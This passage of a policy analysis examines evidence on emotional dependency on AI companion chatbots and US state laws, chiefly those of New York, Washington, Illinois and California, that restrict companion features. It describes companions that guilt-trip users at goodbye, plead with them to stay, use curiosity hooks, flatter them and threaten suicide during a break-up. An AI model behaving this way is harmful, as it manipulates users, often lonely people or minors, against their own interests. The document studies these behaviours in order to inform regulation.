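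The appeal of the warm chatbots also faded. In the first session people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased. About 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less while growing sadder when conversations ended, a pattern Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that a warm chatbot produces one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who use it, or one for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional matters. These cases were identified from trends in questionnaire answers, not clinical diagnoses.

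People became most attached to the moderately warm version, while the warmest one put them off. A rule aimed only at extreme displays of emotion might therefore miss the designs people become most attached to. But the researchers changed humour, personality, simulated emotion and invented experiences all at once, so the trial cannot show which of them a law should target. It also did not test companions that plead with users or use curiosity hooks when they say goodbye.

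Other evidence on design is less consistent. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people using the expressive voice talked for longer than those using text, but at a given level of use they were less lonely and less dependent. This comparison is hard to interpret because the voice affected how long people talked. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports on research suggesting that emotionally intelligent companions may improve users' mental health while harming their relationships with people. Both effects were stronger when users interacted with the companion in augmented reality.

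### Who is most at risk

An average effect near zero can hide serious harm to a few people. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population, but point out that reports of users in mental health crises suggest the effects on vulnerable people are different.

Isolation is the best-documented risk factor. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research finding that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. This is again a correlation, and isolated people also have the most to gain from having someone to talk to. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who tended to avoid their own emotions, or who attached strongly to others, ended up lonelier. Those who had used companion apps before became more dependent on ChatGPT. The researchers did not design the trial to test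 these links, so they treat them as leads for further work.

The evidence on people with mental illness comes largely from individual cases and surveys of users, and not all of it suggests harm. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which some student users of Replika said it had reduced their suicidal thoughts. They also note that such studies cannot establish cause, because people who choose a companion differ from those who do not. A companion could plausibly help one suicidal user and endanger another, depending on what it says.

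Young adults are the heaviest users of companions, according to research cited by Chen and Hiniker. Many people have their first serious relationships between 18 and 25, and good relationships at that age predict later wellbeing. Time spent with a companion could therefore harm them more than it would an older person, but it could also give a shy person some practice. The trials described here did not test either possibility.

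Those trials and long-running surveys also studied adults, so they cannot show how companions affect children, and legislators should not cite the trials as proof of harm to teenagers. The case for protecting minors rests on the deaths and lawsuits that drew legislators' attention, the number of teenagers who use companions, and what is known about adolescents in general. These may be good enough reasons to act, because it would be unethical to run a trial that assigned 13-year-olds to a companion that begs them to stay.

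Among adults, circumstances seem a better guide to risk than age. Older participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial were more likely to become dependent, the opposite of what an age limit assumes. Loneliness is also concentrated at both ends of adult life. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas singles out elderly people and young men in their teens and twenties. An age limit of 18 would cover only part of the younger group and none of the older one. This doesn't show that a 14-year-old is as safe as a 40-year-old, and operators can at least try to check a new user's age, whereas they have no comparable way of checking whether that user has friends.

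### When a companion changes or disappears

Restricting companions can also hurt users. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The authority gave the company 20 days to comply with its requirements. Replika strengthened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play for users worldwide without warning them. Companions that users had treated as lovers now responded to their advances with "let's change the subject".

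*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%). The increase is alarming, but such posts remained a small minority, and people who post on Reddit are probably more attached to Replika than most users. In late March, Replika restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

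The researchers then asked 320 companion users to imagine an update that made their companion cold and rejecting. Participants rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 if the update changed nothing. The rating fell to 39 if they could return to the old version.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in other cases. The researchers compiled 30 in which a company changed or withdrew a companion, including OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. Safety or regulation, including app-store rules, was a reason for half of them. For 19 cases, the researchers used automated classifiers to measure distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used unrelated communities to account for wider trends.

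In an average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%, although the interval for suicidal thoughts included zero. The odds of suicidal expression were about 46% higher after changes that cut off something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular character or romantic conversation, than after other changes. The odds that a post expressed loneliness were about 49% higher when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old model, than when it did. These figures describe communities, not individuals, and part of the rise may come from upset users posting more often. The researchers also selected many of the cases partly because users had reacted badly. Even so, the finding on practical help is useful to anyone drafting a law.

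Changes made for safety can therefore cause distress, but how much depends on what the operator removes and how. The Italian order did not require Replika to make every companion cold overnight. Legislators can reduce the risk by banning specific behaviour, such as guilt-tripping a user who says goodbye, while leaving the companion's memory, personality and warmth intact. They can also require advance notice of changes and a way to save conversations. Notice alone may not be enough. Do and colleagues found no clear link between better communication and a milder immediate reaction, though they cite an experiment in which a warning reduced feelings of loss.

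Replika eventually gave users the option to go back, but this is harder to write into a law, because a legislature cannot ban a behaviour and let users switch it back on. A long transition also leaves the harmful behaviour in place in the meantime. Waiting several months may be reasonable for a rule about how often a companion says it missed someone, but not for one about companions that threaten suicide when users try to leave. If a law removes a whole group of users, as a ban on minors does, drafting it narrowly cannot preserve their relationships with their companions, so those users need a gradual end to access and someone to contact if they are struggling.

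## Bans on simulated emotional need

To stop companions from pleading with users, legislators must define the behaviour precisely enough for operators to test for it and courts to recognise it. This is difficult because simulated emotional need can be an explicit claim ("I missed you"), a request ("please don't leave") or a reproachful tone. American states have tried several wordings, which differ most in how they treat messages that keep a user talking without mentioning a feeling.

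### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill, S9051B, on October 28, 2026. The state Assembly had passed it unanimously (Gioino, 2026, *As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action*). *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), the text of the bill, makes it unlawful to provide "unsafe AI companion features" to minors in the state, or to anyone whose age the operator has not checked. It defines these as design features that do any of twelve things "at any point" in an interaction.

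| Item | What the feature does |
|---|---|
| (a) | Suggests that the companion is a real or fictional person or character that is human, alive or has human emotions |
| (b) | States or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them |
| (c) | Presents output as the companion's personal opinions or emotional appeals |
| (d) | Flatters the user or engages in sycophancy |
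| (e) | Raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response |
| (f) | Uses health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session |
| (g) | Deceives minors about the companion being a machine without feelings |
| (h) | Simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general has identified by regulation |
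| (i) | Promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse |
| (j) | Encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and appropriate adults |
| (k) | Optimises engagement in a way that overrides the companion's safety guardrails |
| (l) | Produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material |

In the sponsor's memo, as Brinsa (2026) describes it in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, the sponsor objects to chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them and use guilt to keep those users talking. Items (a), (b) and (c) cover that behaviour but are much broader, because they also apply when the user is not trying to leave and require no proof of harm or intent to manipulate.

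Item (k), which appears to be the one aimed at engagement, applies only when engagement overrides a safety guardrail. It therefore does not restrict how an operator handles goodbyes if the operator has never set a guardrail for them.

### Who the New York law covers and when it starts

The law applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". That almost certainly includes ChatGPT and other general assistants, although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation that applies the definition to a specific product. The duty falls on whoever provides the system to the user, so a shop or school that offers a licensed model through its own chat window may also be an operator.

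There are three exemptions. The first two cover customer service systems and tools that offer efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, but both apply only if the system cannot respond on other topics. For example, a homework helper that will also chat about a pupil's weekend does not qualify. The third covers a business's internal systems.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The office can ask a court for an injunction, damages, restitution, the operator's profits from the violation and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It can also ask for the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could cost a large operator more than the fines. Operators cannot use their terms of service to escape liability. The law does not define a "violation", so it is unclear whether 1,000 pleading messages to one child would count as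 1,000 violations or one.

Unless the legislature amends it, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, about nine weeks after Governor Hochul signed it. That date appears in the law's last section, in the Associated Press's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) and in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave June 1 and could not reconcile it with the text. An earlier print of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have taken effect 180 days after becoming law, but that would have been in late April, so it does not explain the June date. Hochul also issued an approval memo. Such memos can record an agreement to amend a law later, but they cannot change its effective date.

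### Washington's list of techniques

Washington's HB 2225 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it restricts less of what a companion can say. The House's version, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), applies its rules on manipulation when an operator knows that a user is a minor or directs the companion at minors. The operator must take "reasonable measures" to prohibit manipulative techniques that cause the companion to start or prolong an emotional relationship. The comparisons here use the House text, and later amendments may have changed details.

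The bill lists eight such techniques. The most relevant is simulating "feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user indicates they want to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete their account. The list also includes prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship, and making statements "designed to discourage taking breaks" or to suggest that the minor needs to come back often. Other listed techniques are excessive praise meant to build attachment, imitating a romance, promoting isolation or exclusive reliance on the companion, and encouraging secrecy from parents.

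The last technique on the list is asking for gifts or purchases as though the relationship depended on them. This covers a companion that begs for a present. It may not cover the BIMOBIMO companion, which used up a woman's free messages by quarrelling with her but never asked her to buy anything.

A violation is automatically an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's consumer protection statute, which private plaintiffs can use as well as the state.

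### Connecticut, Illinois and a model law

Connecticut's law forbids offering an AI companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. They say the law's list of such interactions is broader than those in the other state laws they compared.

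The word "capable" could set a very strict standard for language models, because someone can usually coax them into saying almost anything. Even the safest model in Liao and colleagues' stress test sometimes failed, so an operator can foresee that its own companion will too. Connecticut's standard may therefore depend on whether courts read "capable" as referring to a companion's ordinary behaviour or to the worst behaviour a determined tester can produce.

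The Illinois General Assembly's *Companion Artificial Intelligence Protection Act* (2026), SB 3262, would protect adults as well as minors. As introduced in February 2026, it would ban "simulated distress for retention features", which generate unsolicited messages of distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave, cut down or delete an account. The wording is close to Washington's, but adults, unlike minors, could switch the feature on by "specifically" configuring the product to include it. In May the bill had not advanced beyond its introduction, according to Public Citizen's state legislation tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

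The opt-in would let an adult keep a possessive character, such as those in Linky's "Yandere" category. But the bill does not define "specifically configured", so it is unclear whether an adult who picks a character labelled "jealous" has also agreed to be made to feel guilty at every goodbye. An operator could also reward users for switching the feature on, just as Linky and Paradot already give coins to users who enable notifications. The opt-in would work better if the setting were separate, off by default and free of any reward.

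*Model State Law*, drafted by the American consumer group Public Citizen for states to copy, would keep three "human-like" features from minors. "Feeling simulation" means the chatbot presents itself as having humanity, sentience, emotions or desires. "Relationship simulation" means it acts as a friend, partner, therapist or main source of emotional support, and "companionship nudging" means it prompts the user to return for support or company. Families could sue for $100 to $750 per incident, or for their actual losses if higher.

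A note to the model law urges legislators to let operators phase out these features for children who already use them, while barring new users. The distress that Do and colleagues measured after companions changed or disappeared supports this advice. New York's law has no such transition, so a child who has confided in the same character for a year could lose it on January 1.

### The choices legislators make

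| Text | Whom it protects | What breaks the rule | Does care excuse a lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | Minors, and adults whose age the operator has not checked | Providing any of twelve kinds of feature | No such defence in the text |
| Washington HB 2225 (House version) | Known minors, and users of companions directed to minors | Failing to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques | Yes, if the measures were reasonable |
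| Connecticut SB 5 | Minors | Offering a companion foreseeably capable of listed harms | Only if the harm was not reasonably foreseeable |
| Illinois SB 3262 (as introduced) | Everyone, but adults can opt in | Operating a product with the banned features | Partly, because penalties require negligence or intent |
| Public Citizen's model law | Minors | Making human-like features available | No, but intent raises the penalty |

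Outsiders can check a rule about outputs more easily, because a parent can show the attorney general a screenshot, but a rule about design suits operators better because they can control a design more reliably than each reply. New York's wording mixes the two by banning "design features" that "generate outputs" of certain kinds. After one bad reply, an operator could argue that a single accident is not a design feature, and the attorney general could respond that the phrase "at any point" makes one reply enough. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection and AI, has raised the same uncertainty, according to Brinsa.

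Legislators can also regulate how chatbots are trained. By May 2026, both chambers of Tennessee's legislature had passed a bill that, according to Public Citizen's tracker, would make it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. Such a rule holds operators responsible for their training decisions, but investigators would need an operator's internal records to prove a breach. The rule might also not cover pleading that a model learned from fiction.

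Operators can see from a list what they must not do, but they can comply with it and switch to a tactic it omits. Washington combines a list with a standard. Its eight listed techniques follow the word "including", so a court could apply the standard to a ninth technique that also prolongs an emotional relationship. New York has a closed list that the attorney general can extend by regulation. This takes time, but operators can read new regulations in advance, whereas they learn what a standard means only when a court applies it.

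The disagreement over strict duties is largely about who should be responsible for a model's mistakes. New York's law holds the operator responsible, which profits from the product and is the only party able to test it at scale. The law gives operators no grace period to fix a problem after a warning. A "reasonable measures" standard spares an operator that tested and filtered its product but still missed something, but an operator may call a single line of instructions reasonable. Courts could set the bar higher by looking at what competitors achieve. Flourish never used a manipulative farewell in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, so a rival whose companion pleads with users to stay at a third of goodbyes would struggle to show that its measures were reasonable.

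Most of these texts protect only minors, although the experiments on farewells all used adults. This narrower scope is partly defensible, because adults have a stronger claim to choose a companion that simulates emotional need, and legislators can justify protecting children on weaker evidence. But protecting only minors leaves out lonely adults, who may be at greater risk than many teenagers. Virginia's SB 796, listed on Public Citizen's tracker, aims to curb emotional dependence among all users. The state Senate passed it, and the legislature has held it over until 2027.

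### Four messages

The table below applies three of the texts to four messages based on ones that companions send. The operator knows the user is 15. The companion sends "I missed you" when the user opens the app, and the other three just after the user says goodbye. No court has interpreted these clauses, so the answers are interpretations of their wording.

| Message | New York | Washington (House version) | Illinois (as introduced) |
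|---|---|---|---|
| "I missed you" | Banned: claims a human emotion and implies a relationship | Unclear: the distress clause does not apply, but the general rule might | Probably allowed: the user is not leaving |
| "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave" | Banned: implies a relationship and makes an emotional appeal | Covered: simulates distress at a goodbye | Banned for this user; an adult could opt in |
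| "You're leaving already?" | Unclear: may be an emotional appeal | Unclear: may simulate abandonment or discourage a break | Unclear: may simulate abandonment |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Probably allowed | Unclear: may discourage a break | Probably allowed |

The Illinois bill ties its ban to the moment a user leaves, so a companion could lawfully greet a returning user with "I missed you". The bill also bans material misrepresentations about a product's capabilities, which might include a claim to have missed someone, but that clause seems to be meant for more serious deceptions. In Washington, the message's legality could depend on how it is delivered. "I missed you" in a push notification would look much more like prompting the user to return for companionship than the same words in a chat.

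All three texts cover the plea, which is the easy case. In the Illinois text, "unsolicited" more plausibly means that the user did not ask for the distress. An operator might argue that a reply to a goodbye is not "unsolicited" because the user wrote first, but the clause applies only to messages triggered by a user's wish to leave, so that reading would leave it with almost nothing to ban.

"You're leaving already?" is harder to classify because it names no feeling. De Freitas and colleagues call the line guilt-inducing, but Washington and Illinois refer to simulated guilt, which, read literally, means guilt the companion pretends to feel rather than guilt it makes the user feel. Their mention of abandonment may cover the line, because it can sound like someone being left, but it can also express mild surprise at a short chat. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding "or seeking to induce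 guilt in the user".

This gap matters more than a gap in the wording for open pleas of need would. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, protests that it was too soon to leave were more common than those pleas. A clause that covered only open pleas would miss most of the manipulative farewells they recorded.

### The curiosity hook

The curiosity hook kept people engaged longer than any other tactic in the experiments, but bans that target distress and guilt mostly don't cover it, because a companion can use it without claiming to feel anything.

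Under New York's law, "I want to say one more thing" arguably expresses an emotion, but few people would understand it that way. Public Citizen's model law is more likely to cover the phrase because its definition of feeling simulation includes "desires". But that definition would also cover "I want to make sure I've understood your question", and an operator could avoid it by dropping "I want", since "Before you go, one more thing" is just as effective at keeping a user in the conversation.

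Washington's clause on discouraging breaks fits best of the three in the table, though the state's general rule might also apply. The clause covers only statements "designed" to discourage breaks, so the state may have to show that the operator intended the effect, or at least knew of it and kept the feature. It is also debatable whether someone who says goodnight is taking a break. New York's attorney general could add hooks to the banned list by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. A promise of "one more thing" that turns out to be trivial might count as deceptive.

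A legislature could directly target tactics that keep users from leaving by regulating how a companion responds to a goodbye, rather than the emotions it simulates. Once a user said they were leaving, the companion would have to acknowledge it and could not withhold information or raise a new subject to delay them. The rule would need exceptions for safety, such as when a user has just mentioned suicide, and for useful reminders the user has requested.

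There is a case for not banning the hook, because it delayed people only briefly in the experiment and caused no measurable resentment. Pleas and restraint are worse for users, even if they delay them for less time. But this argument is weaker for an app that uses a hook every night with a 14-year-old who should be asleep. A goodbye rule would also cover "No, you're not going", which expresses neither distress nor guilt. If legislators mainly want to protect a user's ability to leave, a goodbye rule would do more than a longer list of banned simulated emotions.

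### How an operator can comply

The easiest method is to add rules to the instructions that the model receives with every message, which an operator can do in an afternoon without changing the model itself. The rules might tell the model never to claim feelings and to answer a goodbye with a short goodbye. But the model may give more weight to a character description that calls for a jealous lover, or follow the rules less closely as a conversation grows. Longer conversations failed more often in Liao and colleagues' stress test, so operators should test those too.

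The operator can also retrain the model by collecting many examples of users leaving, pairing each with an acceptable reply and adjusting the model until such replies become more likely. This should be more reliable than an instruction, but it costs more, and an operator that rents its model from another company may have little access to the training. A model that has learned never to express need may also become cold in general, and Replika users reacted badly when their companions seemed colder in 2023.

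An output filter is a second program that reads each draft reply before the user sees it, and blocks the reply or asks the model to try again. Filters miss some violations and block some harmless replies, and the second error can easily be more common. Suppose an app sends minors a million replies a day, of which 1% break the rule. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will stop 9,500 bad replies and 19,800 harmless ones, and let 500 bad replies through. If each of those 500 were a separate violation in New York, the maximum penalty would be $12.5 million a day. A court would be unlikely to order anything close to that, but the possibility gives operators a reason to set their filters too strictly.

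The wording of the law affects how well a filter can work. New York's rule applies to the whole conversation, so the filter has to check every reply, including "I'm happy to help" and "I'm sorry about your dog", which both literally claim an emotion. Washington's distress clause applies only when the user wants to leave or cut down, so there are far fewer replies to check. However, the filter must first detect that the user is leaving, and teenagers often say so with "brb" or "mum's calling".

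An operator can screen a user-written character's description when the user publishes it, but a harmless description can still produce a companion that threatens suicide during a break-up, as one of Chen and Hiniker's participants found. The operator therefore needs to check the conversations as well as the description.

Brinsa argues that New York's law governs what a system does when it runs, so an internal policy against flattering children is little help to an operator whose chatbot flatters one anyway. That is a fair reading of the prohibition, but testing and records could still help an operator, because the law sets a maximum penalty rather than a fixed one and the attorney general decides which cases to bring. Many operators will probably build a plain version of their product for minors and users whose age they haven't verified, and keep the emotional version for adults who prove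 their age.

### Objections to New York's law

The main complaint about the New York law is that it forbids ordinary kindness. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from the state's business lobby, objected to an earlier version of the bill, using the example of an AI tutor that tells a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer". Under the final text, that sentence could count as an opinion, flattery or both. The Future of Privacy Forum's example, which Brinsa quotes, is a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Forum, told LaCasse that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

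The objection to the ban on opinions seems right. Item (c) bans a chatbot's personal opinions even when a child asks for them, so a pupil who asks which of two essay openings is better may get a list of features instead of an answer. An operator could comply by having the model write "this opening is clearer because it states the argument", which gives the same advice without the personal framing. That would solve many of the tutoring cases, though it suggests the ban will change chatbots' phrasing more than their influence.

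There are good reasons to regulate flattery, since sycophancy can harm a child who is seeking approval for a bad idea. But the law gives no test to distinguish it from deserved praise. Washington's version covers only praise that is excessive and "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", so it would not restrict a tutor that praises good work.

Some of the Business Council's examples are weak. It claimed the rule on emotional questions would cover "How can I help you today?", which does not ask about an emotion. "How are you feeling?" is a better example, because a chatbot that checks on a child's mood without being asked would break the rule. The rule could therefore prevent a useful conversation with a child who would not have raised the subject, but it would also prevent an app from using such questions to draw a child into confiding in it.

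The memory rule causes the strangest results. The Future of Privacy Forum imagines a child who mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot may be unable to use the earlier conversation to warn the child. The rule can also apply before the twelve-hour limit is reached, because it covers anything personal from a previous session, even one that ended ten minutes ago. The law does not define a session.

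A chatbot can partly get round this by warning every child that the bar contains peanuts, or by asking about allergies again. The rule covers information "acquired from the user", so an allergy that a parent enters in the settings may fall outside it. LaCasse quotes Hochul as saying that chatbots could no longer "keep" sensitive health information about minors, but the text restricts its use and does not ban storage. An exception for safety information would have been simple to write, and would have preserved the rule's main purpose, which is to stop a companion from using what a child confided earlier to seem like a friend.

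Supporters of the bill say its breadth is necessary. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that worked on the bill, points out that more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companions. It argues that children who start with homework and move on to personal matters come to see the replies as advice from a trusted friend. On this view, a law limited to companion apps would miss the many attachments that begin in general-purpose chatbots. This is a good reason to define chatbots broadly, but a weaker reason for the wide list of features, since Washington's list could also apply to general assistants.

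The legislature also amended the bill to address some objections. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* describes the version introduced in January, which covered chatbots' use of pronouns and let affected users sue. The signed law does neither, and it adds the exemption for research and technical assistance. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, still says that the law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools and coding assistants, and that its vague language raises free speech concerns. The attorney general can issue rules to clarify the twelve items, but those rules cannot remove an item from the statute.

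The law's most serious omission is an exception for role-play that a user has asked for. Item (a) expressly includes a "fictional individual or character". A chatbot can still write a minor a story about a lonely knight, because the story does not suggest that the chatbot is the knight. But it breaks the rule if it plays the knight at the minor's request. It also breaks the rule if it plays a waiter in a French lesson or Abraham Lincoln in a history project.

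The legislature had some reason to avoid a general exception for fiction. Character.AI presented its companions as characters, including the one Sewell Setzer used, and an operator could escape the ban by calling every companion fictional. A narrower exception could allow role-play with a set task and a fixed end, while still banning romance, claims of a real relationship and pleas for the user to stay. A chatbot playing a French waiter could then take a pupil's order, but could not tell her that it had missed her.

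## Limits on time, notifications and paid access

Legislators can also regulate the app rather than what the companion says, by limiting how long a session lasts, when the app can send notifications and how it sells access. These rules are easier to check than rules about tone, but they are blunt, since a time limit ends helpful conversations as well as manipulative ones.

### Reminders that the companion is an AI

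The most common rule requires operators to interrupt conversations with a notice that the companion is an AI. New York's law, the first, took effect on November 5, 2025 and is separate from the one Hochul signed in October 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025), users of every age must see the notice at the start of a session and at least every three hours after that. California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. It requires a notice every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors, but the notice must also remind them to take a break.

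Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). An early draft of the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546* also had an hourly reminder, but the final version, *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), set the interval at three hours.

| Law or bill | Who sees repeated AI notices | How often | Break prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
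| New York's 2025 law | Everyone | Every three hours | No |
| California SB 243 | Known minors | Every three hours | Yes |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | Every three hours | Yes |
| Washington HB 2225 | Everyone | Every three hours; hourly for known minors and on companions directed at minors | No |
| Illinois SB 3262 (as introduced) | Everyone, but adults can switch the notice off | Always visible in text chat; otherwise every 30 minutes | No |

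Someone who uses Character.AI for its reported average of two hours a day would never see California's three-hourly reminder, even if they did all their chatting in one sitting. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that the law does not define a "continuing" interaction or how long a pause restarts the count. An operator could restart it whenever a user puts the phone down for five minutes.

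The companion can also undercut the notice in its next reply, for example by telling the user to ignore it because their love is real. The final text of Washington State's law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice.

California's SB 243 requires a break reminder every three hours for known minors. A newer law, SB 1119, replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with a longer set. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the new law's effective date and July 1 as the start of most of its duties. If those dates are right, no California statute will require break reminders for minors in the first half of 2027. Operators may well keep them anyway, since removing a working feature for six months would look bad and save almost nothing.

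### Whether reminders help

An AI notice is most useful to someone who has forgotten, or never knew, that they are talking to a machine, but few adults seem to be in that position. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed policy with a chatbot. Of the 509 participants who saw no label, 98% knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI, compared with 99% of those who saw one. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label, which suggests that people don't pay much attention to such notices. But the participants were not in a relationship with the chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

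The experiment also tested a notice disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade the user, and this did make the chatbot less persuasive. A companion app could similarly tell users that it earns more when they keep chatting. That might help more than repeated reminders that the companion is software, though it would need to be tested separately.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human could also hurt the people they are meant to protect, argue Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, in a February 2026 opinion paper. They think mandatory reminders are unlikely to do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Someone who turns to a companion out of loneliness may feel worse when reminded that it isn't a person.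 In the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message said they wanted to join the chatbot in its reality. The researchers expect reminders to be less risky in less emotional conversations.

This argument rests on individual cases and psychological theory, and the researchers want studies of how reminders affect dependence and which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026). It is plausible, but it applies mainly to the AI notice. A break reminder such as "You've been chatting for an hour" does not tell a lonely user that their friend is unreal. Washington's law therefore seems to require the wrong kind of reminder, because minors must be shown the AI notice every hour but never a suggestion to stop.

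No researcher seems to have published a trial of break reminders in companion apps. An operator could run one cheaply by randomly assigning accounts to different reminder intervals and comparing how long and how late at night people chat. Legislators are currently choosing between reminders every hour and every three hours without knowing whether either has any effect.

### California's time and notification limits

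Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. The law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text, which also requires risk assessments and independent audits. From July 1, 2027, an operator that lets under-18s use its companions must give them four default settings that only a parent can change:

- The companion does not use earlier conversations in later ones.
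- Push notifications are off.
- A continuous session lasts no more than one hour.
- Total chatting with the operator's companions lasts no more than two hours a day.

If no parent links an account, the defaults stay in place. Operators can leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective controls to stop memory from weakening the companion's safety measures. The memory rule exempts information needed to keep a child safe, so a chatbot in California could remember a child's peanut allergy, which New York's law may force it to ignore.

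An operator that prefers not to determine users' ages can apply the children's protections to everyone. Adults would then be subject to the two-hour limit until the operator actually knew they were adults.

The one-hour session limit makes a three-hourly reminder pointless for most children. SB 1119 requires only "usage reminders" and periodic AI notices, without setting an interval, so if a parent raises the limit, the operator can decide how far apart to space them.

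The daily limit would affect an app like Character.AI much more than ChatGPT, because Character.AI's average active user would roughly reach it. This may partly explain OpenAI's support for the bill, which Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a June version as too prescriptive and burdensome, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

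Daily time limits on companion chatbots could interfere with homework. If a general assistant counts as a companion chatbot, the limit covers everything a child does with it, so a pupil who spends two hours revising chemistry could lose access for the rest of the day. Parents can prevent this by changing the settings, but some won't.

Children can also get round the limits. The daily total applies to each operator separately, so a child with accounts on apps from three operators can chat for six hours. The law sets no minimum length for the break between one-hour sessions. It also sets no night-time cut-off, so a child can use the whole allowance between midnight and 2 a.m.

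The notification rule is probably the more useful of the two, because it stops the app from starting conversations the child would not otherwise have had. A child in California would need a parent to change the setting before accepting the coins that Linky and Paradot offer for turning on notifications. The June version would have barred notifications only during certain hours, so the companion could still have messaged a child after school. The final rule is stricter, but it covers only "push notifications", a term it does not define, so operators may try emails or text messages. A separate clause requires reasonable measures to stop the companion, on any channel, from discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently.

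The limits are best understood as a precaution. Studies of heavy use have not found a point at which chatting becomes harmful, so the one-hour and two-hour limits are legislators' estimates. An abrupt cut-off could upset a child who is attached to the companion. The time limit also has no exception for a child in crisis, although the operator must separately refer that child to a crisis service. A sensible operator would warn users ten minutes before the end and keep crisis help available after the chat closes.

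### Rewards on a variable schedule

Illinois's SB 3262 would ban rewards or affirmations that a companion delivers on a "variable ratio or variable interval" schedule to maximise engagement time. The terms come from behavioural psychology. On a fixed-ratio schedule, by contrast, an app might give the user a gift with every tenth message. The user then knows that the next nine messages will earn nothing, so each gift is a natural place to stop.

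On a variable-ratio schedule, each message has a one-in-ten chance of earning a gift, however many messages have already earned nothing. Gifts still take ten messages on average. The user has a 35% chance of getting nothing from ten messages and a 12% chance of getting nothing from twenty, so a long run without a gift is normal and doesn't signal that it is time to quit. Slot machines work this way. Psychologists have found that behaviour rewarded on such a schedule tends to be steady and slow to fade after the rewards stop. On a variable-interval schedule, the reward becomes available after an unpredictable time, which encourages users to keep checking.

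Linky's randomly drawn cards, which users pay for with coins, are the clearest example of random rewards among the apps described here, but the Illinois bill might not cover them. It applies only to rewards intended to maximise engagement time, and Linky could argue that the cards are intended to sell coins. The bill also excludes daily login rewards, because they follow a fixed schedule.

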